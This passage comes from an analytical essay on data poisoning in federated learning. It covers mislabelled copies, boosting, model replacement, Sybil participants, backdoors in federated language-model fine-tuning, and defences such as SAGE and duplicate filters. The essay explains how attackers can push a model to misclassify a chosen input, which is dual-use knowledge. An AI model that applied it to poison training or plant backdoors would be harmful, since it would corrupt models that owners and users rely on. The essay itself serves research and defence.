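This is the same step that pooled training would take. In the sandal test, the copies would supply one seventh of the terms in the malicious participant's gradient, and that participant's weight would be 7,000/61,000. The copies' share of the combined update would therefore be 1/61, or 1.6%, the same as their share of a pooled batch. If the server ignored the extra pictures and gave every participant a weight of 0.1, the share would be 1/70, or 1.4%.

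So the server's scaling barely weakens the attack when participants send an update after every training step. Pooled training also averages each copy with thousands of clean pictures, but the attack can still succeed because the copies' small effects on the model add up over many steps.

The equality holds only for a single step of plain gradient descent. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists this procedure separately from federated averaging. The participants in Bhagoji and colleagues' paper took far more steps, around 500 per round, judging by a comparison of training times in its appendix.

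### What changes with many local steps

After its first few training steps, the malicious participant has a different model from everyone else, so its mislabelled copies now affect that model instead of the shared one.

To see why this matters, let s be a network's score for the sandal photograph, defined as the logarithm of the probability of "sneaker" divided by the probability of "sandal". A negative score means that the network answers "sandal". If the other eight classes get almost no probability, the strength with which each poisoned copy pushes the score up is

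1/(1 + e^s)

which is the probability that the network still gives to "sandal". At a score of −5, the strength is 0.993. At +5 it is 0.007, so a thousand copies together push only about as hard as seven did at the start.

In pooled training, this fading doesn't hurt the attacker, because it begins only once the shared model gives the wrong answer. If clean batches then lower the score again, the next copy pushes harder. In federated training, the push fades as soon as the malicious participant's own model gives the wrong answer, even if the global model is still far from doing so, and the remaining local steps achieve little.

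Adding more copies raises the score, s, only slightly. If s rises at a rate proportional to the number of copies times the strength of each copy's push, then s + e^s grows in proportion to the number of copies times the length of training. Once s is well above zero, e^s is much larger than s, so the score grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies. Ten times as many copies add about 2.3 to the score.

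Now consider what the server does with this score. Suppose that after local training the nine honest models give the sandal a score of −5 and the poisoned model gives it +5. If scores average in the same way as weights, the global model's score is

0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 5 = −4

The probability of "sneaker" rises from 0.7% to 1.8%, and the global model still confidently classifies the input as "sandal". The poisoned model would need a score above 45 to bring the average above zero. The table extends the invented example to more copies.

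| Number of copies, relative to the first row | Poisoned model's score | Global model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0 | −4.0 |
| 10 | +7.4 | −3.8 |
| 100 | +9.7 | −3.5 |
| about 200,000,000,000,000,000 | +45 | 0 |

Under these assumptions, the attacker cannot make up for a small aggregation weight by adding more copies. A participant with weight α needs its model to score above 5(1 − α)/α to outweigh honest models that score −5. This threshold is 10 for one of three equally weighted participants and 495 for one of a hundred.

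### Why the effect may not build up over the rounds

The calculation covers a single round, but the malicious participant in Bhagoji and colleagues' test took part in every round. If the honest participants left the sandal's score unchanged, the poison would accumulate. The global score would rise from −5 to −4, then to −3.1, and would pass zero in the seventh round, so averaging alone would only delay the attack.

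The honest participants must also undo some of the change. Together they train on about 5,400 correctly labelled sandals. If the malicious update makes the global model slightly more likely to classify sandals in general as sneakers, their training corrects this and also lowers the target's score. Suppose each round of training by every honest participant removes a fixed share of the gap between the global score and −5, while the poisoned model's score always returns to +5.

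| Share of the gap that honest training removes per round | Global score in the long run | First round with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +5.0 | 7 |
| 5% | +1.9 | 9 |
| 10% | +0.3 | 15 |
| 20% | −1.4 | never |
| 50% | −3.2 | never |
| 100% | −4.0 | never |

The attack fails permanently if honest training removes more than a ninth (about 11%) of the gap. With ten times as many copies and a poisoned score of 7.4, that limit rises to about 16%. The number of copies therefore has some influence, but a modest correction by the honest participants is enough to cancel it.

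It is hard to say how much of the poisoning honest training removes in a real network. It should quickly restore the correct label for a sandal with many close neighbours in the honest data, but might not for an odd-looking one, whose wrong label the network can store as an isolated exception. Bhagoji and colleagues ran a larger test with 100 participants, of whom the server picked ten at random in each round. The attacker manipulated its update directly and planted the wrong answer, but the wrong answer was missing in some rounds because only honest participants had sent updates. Honest training can evidently remove even a strong effect quickly.

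The assumption that scores average like weights is exact for a linear classifier and approximately true for a neural network if the updates are small. It can fail for larger updates. Suppose a network recognises the copied photograph through two weights in successive layers, both starting at zero, whose product is added to the score. If the malicious participant raises both to 3, they add 9. If the other nine participants leave them at zero, averaging reduces each weight to 0.3 and the product to 0.09, a hundredth of the original effect instead of a tenth. With other starting values the effect could shrink less, so the tables illustrate a mechanism and don't predict the outcome of an experiment.

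Another of Bhagoji and colleagues' tests, which they call implicit boosting, fits the account of fading pushes. The malicious participant lowers the loss on the mislabelled sandal for an estimate of the next global model, in which its own update counts for only a tenth, instead of multiplying its update. The push therefore lasts until the estimated global model, and not just the participant's own model, gives the wrong answer. This attack succeeded in four of ten rounds, although the server scaled the update down just as before. It took about 2,000 steps per round, four times as many as honest training. The comparison with data poisoning isn't exact, because the attacker trained only on the target and ignored its clean pictures.

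### Multiplying the malicious part of the update

Bhagoji and colleagues' main attack uses explicit boosting and needs no copies. The malicious participant trains for five steps on a single example, the sandal labelled "sneaker", and multiplies the resulting update by ten to cancel its aggregation weight. In the score example, local training raises the sandal's score from −5 to +5, and the whole increase remains after averaging.

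The global model gave "sneaker" a probability of 63% in the second round, 93% in the third and 99% in the fourth. It later reached good accuracy on the other pictures. When the attacker estimated the honest participants' next updates from their previous ones and allowed for them in its own training, the probabilities were 82%, 98% and 100%.

| Attack by one of ten participants | Mislabelled examples | What the server receives | Result |
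|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | up to 1,000 copies | ordinary update | no misclassification |
| Implicit boosting | 1 | update aimed at the next global model | success in 4 of 10 rounds |
| Explicit boosting | 1 | malicious update × 10 | 93% confidence by round 3 |

A participant that controls its update can succeed with one mislabelled example, even though a thousand copies failed when it trained honestly, so the number of mislabelled examples clearly doesn't explain why one attack worked and the other didn't.

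Boosting can have the side effect of lowering the model's accuracy. On a second data set, of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the same attack lowered accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%. Attacking ten pictures at once also reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. Bhagoji and colleagues had considerable success developing variants that did less damage and looked more like honest updates.

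Bhagoji and colleagues note that combining the two methods, by training on the 1,000 copies and then multiplying the whole update by ten, harms the global model. The update contains everything the participant learned in that round, including how to recognise shirts and bags, and boosting multiplies all of it.

Suppose one weight is 1 below its best value and each participant's local training would close the gap completely. The nine honest updates together move it by 0.9. The boosted update moves it by another 1, so it ends 0.9 above the best value. The next round takes it to 0.81 below, and the model keeps swinging back and forth, improving only slowly. Boosting also multiplies the effect of any peculiarities in one participant's 6,000 pictures, an effect that averaging would normally reduce to a tenth.

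### Replacing the whole model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, do multiply the whole update, and their attack usually leaves the model's accuracy intact. The difference lies mainly in the timing. They call the method model replacement. The attacker trains a complete model X that does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. If G is the current global model and the attacker's weight is α, it sends the update

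(1/α) × (X − G)

After averaging, the new global model is G + (X − G) plus the honest participants' contributions. Late in training, the model has already learned most of what all participants have in common, so those contributions mostly cancel out and the new model is close to X.

Overshooting is also less of a problem late in training. The weights are then close to their best values, so multiplying the ordinary learning that remains does little damage. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also lower the attacker's learning rate, which keeps X close to G.

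The two groups agree that model replacement works better late in training, but disagree about whether it works early. Bhagoji and colleagues call it ineffective before the model has converged, while further training is still changing it substantially. Bagdasaryan and colleagues state that it works in any round but is more effective near convergence. In their test on a next-word prediction model, backdoors planted in very early rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after about 90% of the training tended to last.

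Bagdasaryan and colleagues in turn criticise Bhagoji and colleagues' boosting for acting like a higher learning rate on the malicious examples. They argue that this makes the network forget the attack quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round. They also write that boosting works only on small networks and prevents large ones from converging. Honest updates did erase the wrong answer in some rounds, which supports their point about forgetting.

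Their own experiments include a second failure of data poisoning. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 participants, with ten taking part in each round, and tried to make the model classify cars with a certain feature, such as green paint, as birds. One malicious participant using model replacement in a single round raised the success rate to almost 100%, though the rate gradually declined afterward. The same kind of poisoned data without scaling failed to plant the backdoor in one round. Data poisoning worked when the attacker controlled many more participants.

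The failed attack is a weaker test of data poisoning than the one with 1,000 copies, because it used up to 27 different pictures of cars instead of copies of one picture, and the malicious participant took part only once. But the network was larger, the images were in colour, and the participants' data differed, so the contrast between unscaled and scaled updates does not depend on Bhagoji and colleagues' set-up.

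Bagdasaryan and colleagues also give a reason to think that averaging whole training runs is what weakens the poison. They write that plain data poisoning "immediately breaks" an older kind of distributed learning in which the server applies participants' updates directly to the shared model. With federated averaging, they found that the other participants' updates cancel most of the poison and the rest quickly disappears from the global model.

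### The missing pooled control

The test with 1,000 copies would be more informative if Bhagoji and colleagues had also trained the same network on the same 61,000 pictures in one place. They report no such control in their account of the test or in the paper's appendix. Without it, the failure could in principle be due to the network or the photograph rather than federated learning.

The 6,000 correctly labelled sandals seem unlikely to have cancelled the 1,000 copies. If copies must outweigh the target's clean neighbours, each sandal would have needed, on average, more than one sixth of a copy's weight. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, thousands of correctly labelled ships together appeared to count for less than one copy of the target. But those networks were larger and trained for 100 epochs. A three-layer network trained with dropout may distinguish less between similar pictures,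 which would give the sandals more weight.

The closest substitute for the missing control comes from privacy research, which uses repeated text instead of mislabelled pictures. In *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning*, Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020) trained a small word-prediction model on Stack Overflow posts. They inserted 90 phrases of five random words, with between 13 and about 24,500 copies of each. A phrase counted as memorised if the model, given its first word, ranked the correct continuation above two million random ones. In a stricter test, the model had to produce the rest of the phrase by itself.

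They compared pooled and federated training and varied how the text was grouped. In the shuffled versions, they mixed all users' records before training or before dividing them among artificial users. In the others, they kept each real user's records together.

| Training | Phrases memorised, out of 90 | Phrases the model could complete |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, shuffled records | 52–54 | 42–45 |
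| Federated averaging, shuffled records | 65–69 | 56–58 |
| Pooled, records grouped by user | 37–51 | 19–39 |
| Federated averaging, records grouped by user | 19–26 | 0–2 |

When records were shuffled, federated averaging memorised more phrases than pooled training did, so averaging updates does not prevent a model from learning rare examples. Memorisation fell sharply only when federated averaging was used and the copies stayed with a few users.

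Two groups of phrases had the same expected number of copies, but the second group's copies were spread over ten times as many users. In the first group, about one user in 50,000 held each phrase, and it replaced 10% of that user's records. In the second, one user in 5,000 held each phrase, and it replaced 1%. Pooled training on shuffled records memorised at least one phrase from the first group in every run. Federated averaging with real users memorised none from the first group, but at least one from the second in every run.

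This fits the idea that extra copies on one device add little, but users' absence from most rounds also mattered. Each round involved 500 to 5,000 of about 392,000 users, so in most rounds no participant held a phrase from the first group, and the model had time to forget it. Bhagoji and colleagues' malicious participant took part in every round. Random phrases should also be easier to plant than a wrong label for a sandal, because few similar clean examples contradict them.

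Much larger language models show a smaller difference between pooled and federated training. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, fine-tuned models with at least 1 billion parameters on medical questions and answers, with patient records added. They inserted 30% of the records ten times each. Three participants trained for one epoch per round over five rounds. A record counted as memorised if the model could continue it word for word for 50 tokens.

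Federated training generally led to less memorisation than pooled training, though Llama 2 7B memorised slightly more under federated training. Bossy and colleagues describe the federated rates as alarmingly high when participants updated all the weights, and memorisation increased with every round. Updating only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computation, reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten.

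Each of three participants influences the average far more than one of ten does. By the formula for equal participants, a poisoned model would need a score of 10 with three participants, instead of 45 with ten. So the high rates are compatible with the failure of the 1,000 copies, although Bossy and colleagues spread the records over all three participants and none of the records contradicted other training data. Their results are a reason not to assume that federated learning prevents a model from learning repeated examples.

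### How much the failure proves

Bhagoji and colleagues tested data poisoning on one data set, with one small network and one malicious participant. They don't report how many sandals they tried or how often they repeated the training. They also give no probabilities for the failed attack, and say only that it was "completely ineffective". The global model might have given "sneaker" a probability of 0.1% or of 40%, and if it was 40%, a slightly stronger attack might succeed.

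The test may also have been too short. Training stopped at 91% accuracy, which the other attacks in the paper reached after about a dozen rounds. In the invented example where honest training removes 10% of the gap, the wrong answer first appears in round 15, so a 12-round experiment would miss it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues expect deployed federated models to keep training for years, which would give a persistent attacker many more rounds.

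The failure is good evidence that a large number of poisoned copies may not matter when one participant with a tenth of the weight holds them all. It does not establish that data poisoning fails in federated learning generally, although later literature sometimes treats it as if it did. A 2026 review, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, still reports that dirty-label poisoning can be largely ineffective in federated learning because averaging may dilute the poison, but the one-step calculation shows that dilution alone is not enough to make it ineffective.

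Repeating the test with copies of one input would settle several of these questions, but recent experiments mostly study other attacks. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), one or more of ten participants relabel all their drawings of circles as doughnuts, or add a white pattern to the corner of other drawings and relabel those. *FedGraph* (2026) studies backdoors in language models, where up to four of ten participants poison half their data and also manipulate their updates. In *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), a language model produced noticeably more harmful content when 20% of the participants were malicious. None of these experiments isolates the effect of adding more copies of a single input.

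Some newer work also drops the assumption that one attacker holds all the poisoned data. *ProtegoFed* (2026) considers poisoned examples scattered across all participants' data, including that of honest participants who collected them without noticing. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), a backdoor in a language model worked more than 70% of the time when 2% of each affected participant's data was poisoned. That is at most 2% of all the data, close to the 1.6% that had no effect in the sandal test. The attacks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but when several participants hold poisoned data, their updates push the global model in the same direction, whereas a lone attacker's update is averaged with clean updates from everyone else.

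## Many poisoned participants and the conditions of deployed systems

The aggregation weights of poisoned participants add up. If ten of 50 equally weighted participants are poisoned, they have a fifth of the total weight, which leaves the honest participants less weight to undo the damage. Tolpegin and colleagues measured the effect for an attack on a whole class of pictures.

### Relabelling a class

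The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, each divided at random among 50 participants. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five participants, who each trained for one epoch. The malicious ones relabelled all their pictures of one class as another and otherwise trained honestly. The table shows how many percentage points the model lost in recall for the attacked class, which is the share of that class's test pictures that the model classifies correctly.

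| Malicious participants | Dogs relabelled as cats | Trousers relabelled as dresses | Shirts relabelled as T-shirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 50 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 2 of 50 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 of 50 | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 10 of 50 | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 15 of 50 | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 20 of 50 | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| 25 of 50 | 69.2 | 42.0 | 43.4 |

One malicious participant had almost no effect. With 20, the model no longer recognised any dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

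In the table, the number of malicious participants and the number of mislabelled pictures rise together, so the table can't show which matters more. Each participant held about 100 dog pictures, so ten malicious participants had about 1,000 mislabelled ones between them. Comparing one round with the next separates the two effects better, because the stored data stay the same while the number of malicious participants the server picks changes. When the server picked three or four more malicious participants than in the previous round, recall could drop by 40 to 60 points at once, and it could rise by as much when the server picked three or four fewer.

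Timing therefore matters a great deal. When malicious participants took part only before round 75, recall recovered soon after they left, and the final model was about as good as an unpoisoned one. If the last round included at least one malicious participant, final recall was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if it included none. With five malicious participants among 50, the server picks at least one of them in 42% of rounds, so an owner who stopped training one round earlier or later could get a noticeably different model.

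These figures are not success rates for attacks on a single photograph, because the mislabelled dog images all train the model to follow the same general rule, whereas copies of one sandal image train it to make an exception.

### The weight an attacker needs

The invented score example, with −5 for an honest model and +5 for a poisoned one, extends to any number of poisoned participants. Let u be the distance of the global score from −5. Honest training removes a share c of that distance in each round, and the poisoned participants have a combined weight α. One round then changes u to

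u_new = (1 − α)(1 − c)u + 10α

In the long run, the global model gives the wrong answer if u settles above 5, which happens when

c < α/(1 − α)

The right-hand side is simply the ratio of poisoned to honest weight.

| Poisoned share of the weight | Correction per round that stops the attack |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100% |
| 1/3 | 50% |
| 1/5 | 25% |
| 1/10 | 11% |
| 1/50 | 2% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% |

Adding copies raises the required correction only slowly, whereas a second poisoned participant roughly doubles it.

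### When well-chosen data can replace a manipulated update

An attacker may also get further with different data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that in one kind of federated learning, poisoned data can do as much harm as manipulated gradients. In this personalised version, each user n has their own model θₙ, and a penalty keeps it close to a shared global model ρ. Training minimises

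Σ Lₙ(θₙ) + λ Σ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²

where Lₙ measures how badly a user's model fits that user's data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, ρ is the average of all the users' models. Suppose each model is a single number, ten honest users have enough data to hold theirs at 0, and an attacker wants the global model to be 1. The attacker's own model then has to be 11.

The proof turns manipulated gradients into poisoned data in two steps. First, if the gradients converge, the attacker can replace them with one fixed, extreme model. Second, the attacker can replace that model with data labelled as the model would label it. The second step works because these learning methods recover a user's intended model if the user supplies enough data, whatever the other users do.

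A thousand copies of a sandal don't have this effect, because they stop changing the participant's model once it confidently classifies the sandal as a sneaker. For handwritten digits, Farhadkhani and colleagues instead constructed images that would be hard to classify for the model the attacker wanted to produce. Such images provide much more information about where that model's boundaries should be. The attacker used 2,000 of them, against 60,000 genuine digits held by ten honest users, to make a linear classifier read 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and so on. Some of the images had brightness values that no real picture can have. A version with valid values worked equally well but needed far more images.

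The amount of poisoned data needed can also grow quickly with the number of users. In linear regression, one extreme data point is enough in theory, but it would look very unusual. With inputs of ordinary size, the number of points Farhadkhani and colleagues' construction needs grows with the square of the number of users, so ten times as many users would require a hundred times as many points.

The theorem requires a constant learning rate, an attack that converges, and convex losses, which have no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Deep networks generally don't meet these conditions, partly because different sets of weights can compute the same function. But the theory essentially applies if participants train only the last layer of a network. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) likewise limits the equivalence to linear and logistic regression. The reverse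 direction always holds, since anyone with poisoned data can compute the gradients it produces and send those.

Bhagoji and colleagues' thousand-copy test met few of these conditions. It used a three-layer network without personal models, and training stopped at a set accuracy instead of continuing to a minimum. The theorem also guarantees only that some data set will work, and that set need not consist of copies of one photograph. The failure of the copies therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

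Later work comes closer to ordinary neural networks. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, first compute a gradient that would harm the model, then search for images that produce a similar one. The match is imperfect because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values and a network usually has far more weights. Even so, when these images made up 1% of each batch, training with plain gradient descent broke down in three of four runs.

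The result depended heavily on the training method. With Adam, a common method that rescales each step, the same share of poison only delayed the best accuracy from the fourth epoch to the sixth. Manipulated gradients reduced the model to guessing with either method. Bouaziz and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the current weights, can make new poison at every step, and aims to ruin the whole model. Their experiments show that the content of the poison can matter as much as its quantity, but they do not show that data alone could change one chosen answer in federated training.

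### Services with thousands or billions of devices

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that most research on federated poisoning assumes far too powerful an attacker. Earlier studies of attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy typically had 50 to 100 participants, all active in every round, and assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of them. A real service that trains on phones might have from a thousand to ten billion devices, with only a small fraction active in each round.

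They estimate that an attacker could poison the data on at most about 0.1% of these devices, and could manipulate the updates from at most about 0.01%, because that requires breaking into each device. On a service with a billion phones, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones. At their estimate of about $25 per device, buying that many would cost $2.5 million, not counting the cost of modifying and running them.

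Real federated data sets are proprietary, so Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated such services with public data. In one simulation, 34,000 devices held handwritten characters, and the server picked 50 devices in each of 500 rounds. Poisoning the data on 0.1% of the devices lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points according to the paper's introduction, but by about 5 according to its results section. In another simulation, they divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 devices, so 0.1% was a single device. Poisoning it lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, although it could hold 50,000 mislabelled pictures and an average device held 50.

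They consider 5,000 pictures, or 100 times the average, a more realistic maximum for one device. With that limit, the damage was negligible even when 10% of devices were poisoned. Larger poisoned data sets generally did only slightly more damage.

More data could matter much more if it also gave a device more weight in the server's average, as it does in standard federated averaging. If one device had 5,000 pictures and the other 24 in its round had 50 each, that device would have 81% of the weight. Copies would then help the attacker through the server's average instead of through local training. Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend limiting the data each device can contribute, which would prevent this.

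Their reassuring results are about general accuracy, and a model may keep that accuracy and still misclassify the sandal. They point out that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a federated model even with strong defences, while similar poisoning does not affect general accuracy. For a single target input, their description of how often devices take part is more useful than their accuracy results.

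### How often the server selects one device

If the server picks n of N devices at random in each of R rounds, it selects a particular device Rn/N times on average. The chance that it never selects that device is

(1 − n/N)^R

The table applies this to one malicious participant in several systems. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| System | Selected per round | Rounds | Average selections of one participant | Chance of no selection | Weight when selected |
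|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues, 50 participants | 5 | 200 | 20 | almost 0 | 20% |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, 1,000 devices | 25 | 1,000 | 25 | almost 0 | 4% |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, 34,000 devices | 50 | 500 | 0.74 | 48% | 2% |
| Phone app, 1 billion devices | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 0.02% |
| Five hospitals | 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 20% |

In the simulation with 34,000 devices, a single malicious device would have about an even chance of never taking part. If it did take part once, it would raise the sandal's score in the invented example from −5 to −4.8, and honest training in the remaining rounds could undo this.

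An attacker with 0.1% of the devices would control 34. On average, one would take part every 20 rounds, or about 25 times during training. Even if honest training undid none of the damage, the score would only reach about −1, and the model would still answer "sandal". If honest training removed 1% of the gap per round, the score would level off at around −4.

Selecting more devices per round doesn't change a device's average influence. If the server selects n of N devices each round, it picks a given device in n/N of the rounds and gives it a weight of 1/n each time, so the device's average weight is 1/N. This fits Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that the number of devices selected per round had no noticeable effect on data poisoning. The number did matter when attackers sent manipulated updates to a server that used plain averaging, because a single selection can be enough to do serious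 damage.

Selection may not be random in practice. Tolpegin and colleagues note that Google's Gboard keyboard trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi. If honest phones were available a quarter of the time and a malicious one always was, the server would pick the malicious one about four times as often. In the simulation with 34,000 devices, that would mean about three selections instead of 0.74. When Tolpegin and colleagues gave malicious participants 60% to 90% of the places from round 75 onwards, recall could fall by more than 20 points if the attacker controlled at least five of the 50 participants.

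### A few hospitals or banks

Federations of organisations, by contrast, have between two and 100 members by Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate, and every member takes part in every round. If one of five equal hospitals is poisoned, it has a fifth of the weight throughout training, so honest training would have to remove 25% of the gap per round to keep the sandal's label correct. If the poisoned hospital held half of all the data and the server weighted updates by the amount of data, even a complete correction by the others would only produce a tie.

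Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that data poisoning is "completely ineffective" in such federations, based on tests with 50 organisations, each with only 2% of the weight. They assumed that a small share of the organisations' customers or patients supplied bad data, and either spread these people evenly or concentrated them in a few organisations. Neither arrangement noticeably reduced general accuracy. The tests don't show what would happen if one of five hospitals had poisoned data, or whether the model would misclassify one chosen scan.

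They also consider manipulated updates unlikely here, because the members have contracts with one another and use professionally maintained software. An attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital and stay undetected for a long time. This argument is weaker for poisoned data, which can come from outside and pass through software that works as intended.

Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* that differences between the members' data increase the risk of poisoning. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, for instance, the others have few correctly labelled scans that could correct a wrong answer about it.

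Recent experiments on federated fine-tuning of language models mostly use small groups like these, with three participants in Bossy and colleagues' experiments and ten in those in *FedGraph*. The results are therefore more relevant to a few cooperating organisations than to a service with a billion phones.

### Fake participants

An attacker who can't take over many genuine devices may be able to add fake ones, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) simulated a service with 1,200 genuine participants and added fake ones that sent manipulated updates. Sixty fakes were enough to ruin general accuracy under six of the eight defences tested. That is almost 5% of all participants, nearly 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for manipulated updates.

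The two estimates differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how easily fake participants can join the service. Xie and colleagues point out that one laptop can imitate many phones, so a fake participant costs much less than a real device. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the provider keeps fakes out. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its checks before using federated learning.

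Like Shejwalkar and colleagues, Farhadkhani and colleagues cite the billions of fake accounts that Facebook removed in 2019, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that attackers can easily supply large amounts of false data to systems that learn from their users, such as recommendation services. They explicitly reject Shejwalkar and colleagues' view that manipulated gradients are an unrealistic threat, because their own theorem shows that poisoned data can imitate such gradients under certain conditions.

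Both positions are reasonable for different services. A provider that can verify each phone may keep the attacker's share tiny, while one that accepts any new account can't rely on a limit of 0.1%. Even so, fake participants that only train on mislabelled copies would be much weaker than those in Xie and colleagues' experiments. In the score example, 60 such fakes among 1,200 equally weighted genuine participants would fail if honest training removed more than 5% of the gap per round. To stop 240 fakes, honest training would have to remove more than 20% per round.

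## What can be inspected, and which defences have been tested

An owner who gathers training data in one place can check it before training. A reviewer who sees a sandal labelled "sneaker" can correct the label or delete the picture, and the attack fails if reviewers catch every copy. Shafahi and colleagues designed their clean-label attack for data that people check this way, or that outside parties label, as antivirus companies do with malware. They remark that without either obstacle, one mislabelled copy of the target would be enough.

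Their method starts from a genuine picture b of the class the attacker wants the model to give, for example a sneaker. It then searches for a picture p that minimises

‖f(p) − f(x)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

Here x is the sandal, f is the network's representation of a picture just before its last layer, and β balances the two terms. A small first term means the network represents p much as it represents the sandal, and a small second term means p still looks like a sneaker to a person.

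When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer, the boundary between the classes turned by 23 degrees on average, which put the poisoned picture on the side matching its label. The target usually ended up on that side too. When all layers could change, the boundary barely moved. Training changed the earlier layers instead, so that the network again represented the poisoned picture like others of its class, while the target stayed on its original side. This helps to explain why the attack took about 50 poisoned pictures when all layers were trained, instead of one. Changing the earlier layers can't separate a mislabelled copy from the target, because the two are the same picture.

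Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of clean-label poisons, which alter the picture and keep the label. A wrong label is much easier to see, but only if somebody opens the right file. With five mislabelled copies among 600,000 images, a reviewer who checks a random 1% has about a 5% chance of seeing any of them. The reviewer would have to check about 78,000 images for an even chance of seeing one. A reviewer who found one copy might also take it for an honest mistake and leave the other four in place.

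### What a federated server cannot see

One of the two reasons Bhagoji and colleagues give for testing mislabelled copies in federated learning, instead of clean-label poisons, is that participants never share their data, so the attacker doesn't have to worry about how it looks. This holds when the attacker is a participant. But a hospital that collects scans from outside may still have its own staff check the labels, and an outsider who supplied mislabelled scans would have to get past them.

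Their other reason is that a clean-label attacker needs the global model's weights during training, which they consider unavailable in federated learning. This is doubtful, because they also say that every participant the server selects starts from the current global weights, and they list the global weights from earlier rounds among the things a malicious participant knows.

The participant doesn't have the other participants' updates for the current round, so it can't know exactly what the global model will be after averaging. Bhagoji and colleagues' attacker could estimate this from earlier rounds, however. If the server selects a participant only occasionally, the model may change a lot between selections, but the participant could make new poison each time. Clean-label poisoning may well be harder in federated learning, but the participant's limited knowledge of the model doesn't rule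 it out. An attacker has little reason to use it, though, if nobody inspects their data.

A malicious participant can also skip any check on its data or any defensive change to its local training. The server receives only the updates, so most of the defences below protect pooled training, or an honest federated participant who has collected bad data by accident.

### Checks on the data

The simplest check is to search for identical pictures, which a program can do quickly even for millions of images. The same picture under two different labels is an obvious conflict. This check would miss the near-copies that Chen and colleagues used, which look alike but differ in every pixel. A search for similar pictures could find those too, but in a collection of video frames it would also flag many genuine images. No search for duplicates can find a single mislabelled copy if the set contains no other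 picture like it, and in Zhao and Zhang's experiment one copy was enough for each of 500 images. Chen and colleagues did not test duplicate removal.

Chen and colleagues tested an outlier filter that computes the average of all training images, measures how far each image is from that average and removes the furthest 5%. It removed none of the poisoned images, whether they were near-copies of one face or different faces with blended glasses. This isn't surprising, because the filter ignores labels, and a mislabelled face is unusual only in being paired with the wrong name. They don't report how much accuracy would be lost by discarding 5% of the images.

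Counting the pictures under each label doesn't help much either. Chen and colleagues point out that the number of pictures per person in their collection already varied widely, so a few extra would not stand out.

A filter called Deep k-NN does use the labels, flagging a training picture if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. This seems likely to work against a handful of mislabelled copies, although Han and colleagues argue that relying on labels gives no advantage when the attacker manipulates them. If k is 100 and the attacker has added five copies of the sandal, only four of each copy's neighbours are other copies, and most of the remaining 96 are probably sandals with the correct label. The filter should fail only when wrong labels outnumber correct ones around the target. But Han and colleagues tested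 it only on clean-label attacks, where it removed an average of 205 to 406 CIFAR-10 images per setting, of which 46% to 91% were clean.

Their own method, SAGE, starts from a few examples that an expert has verified. For CIFAR-10 they used 22, made up of two clean pictures from each class and two known poisons. A network trained on a different collection measures the similarity sᵢⱼ between each remaining picture i and each verified picture j. The picture's poison score is

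score = Σ gⱼ e^(τsᵢⱼ) / Σ e^(τsᵢⱼ)

where both sums run over the verified pictures, gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean picture, and τ sets how much the most similar pictures dominate. SAGE removes every picture with a score of at least 0.5.

SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisons in tests against three clean-label attacks on single CIFAR-10 targets. The attacks' success rates fell from as high as 100% to at most 5%. SAGE removed 1.5% to 2% of the training set, and a third to a half of the removed examples were clean. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points, and fell most in networks trained from scratch. With SAGE, four clean-label backdoors still worked 13% to 46% of the time, down from about 90% to 94%.

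Han and colleagues did not test mislabelled copies. If the owner had already found two copies of the sandal, SAGE should easily find the rest, because they are nearly identical. It would probably also remove correctly labelled copies of the same photograph, since the score doesn't use class labels. But when there are only five copies, most of the effort goes into finding the first two.

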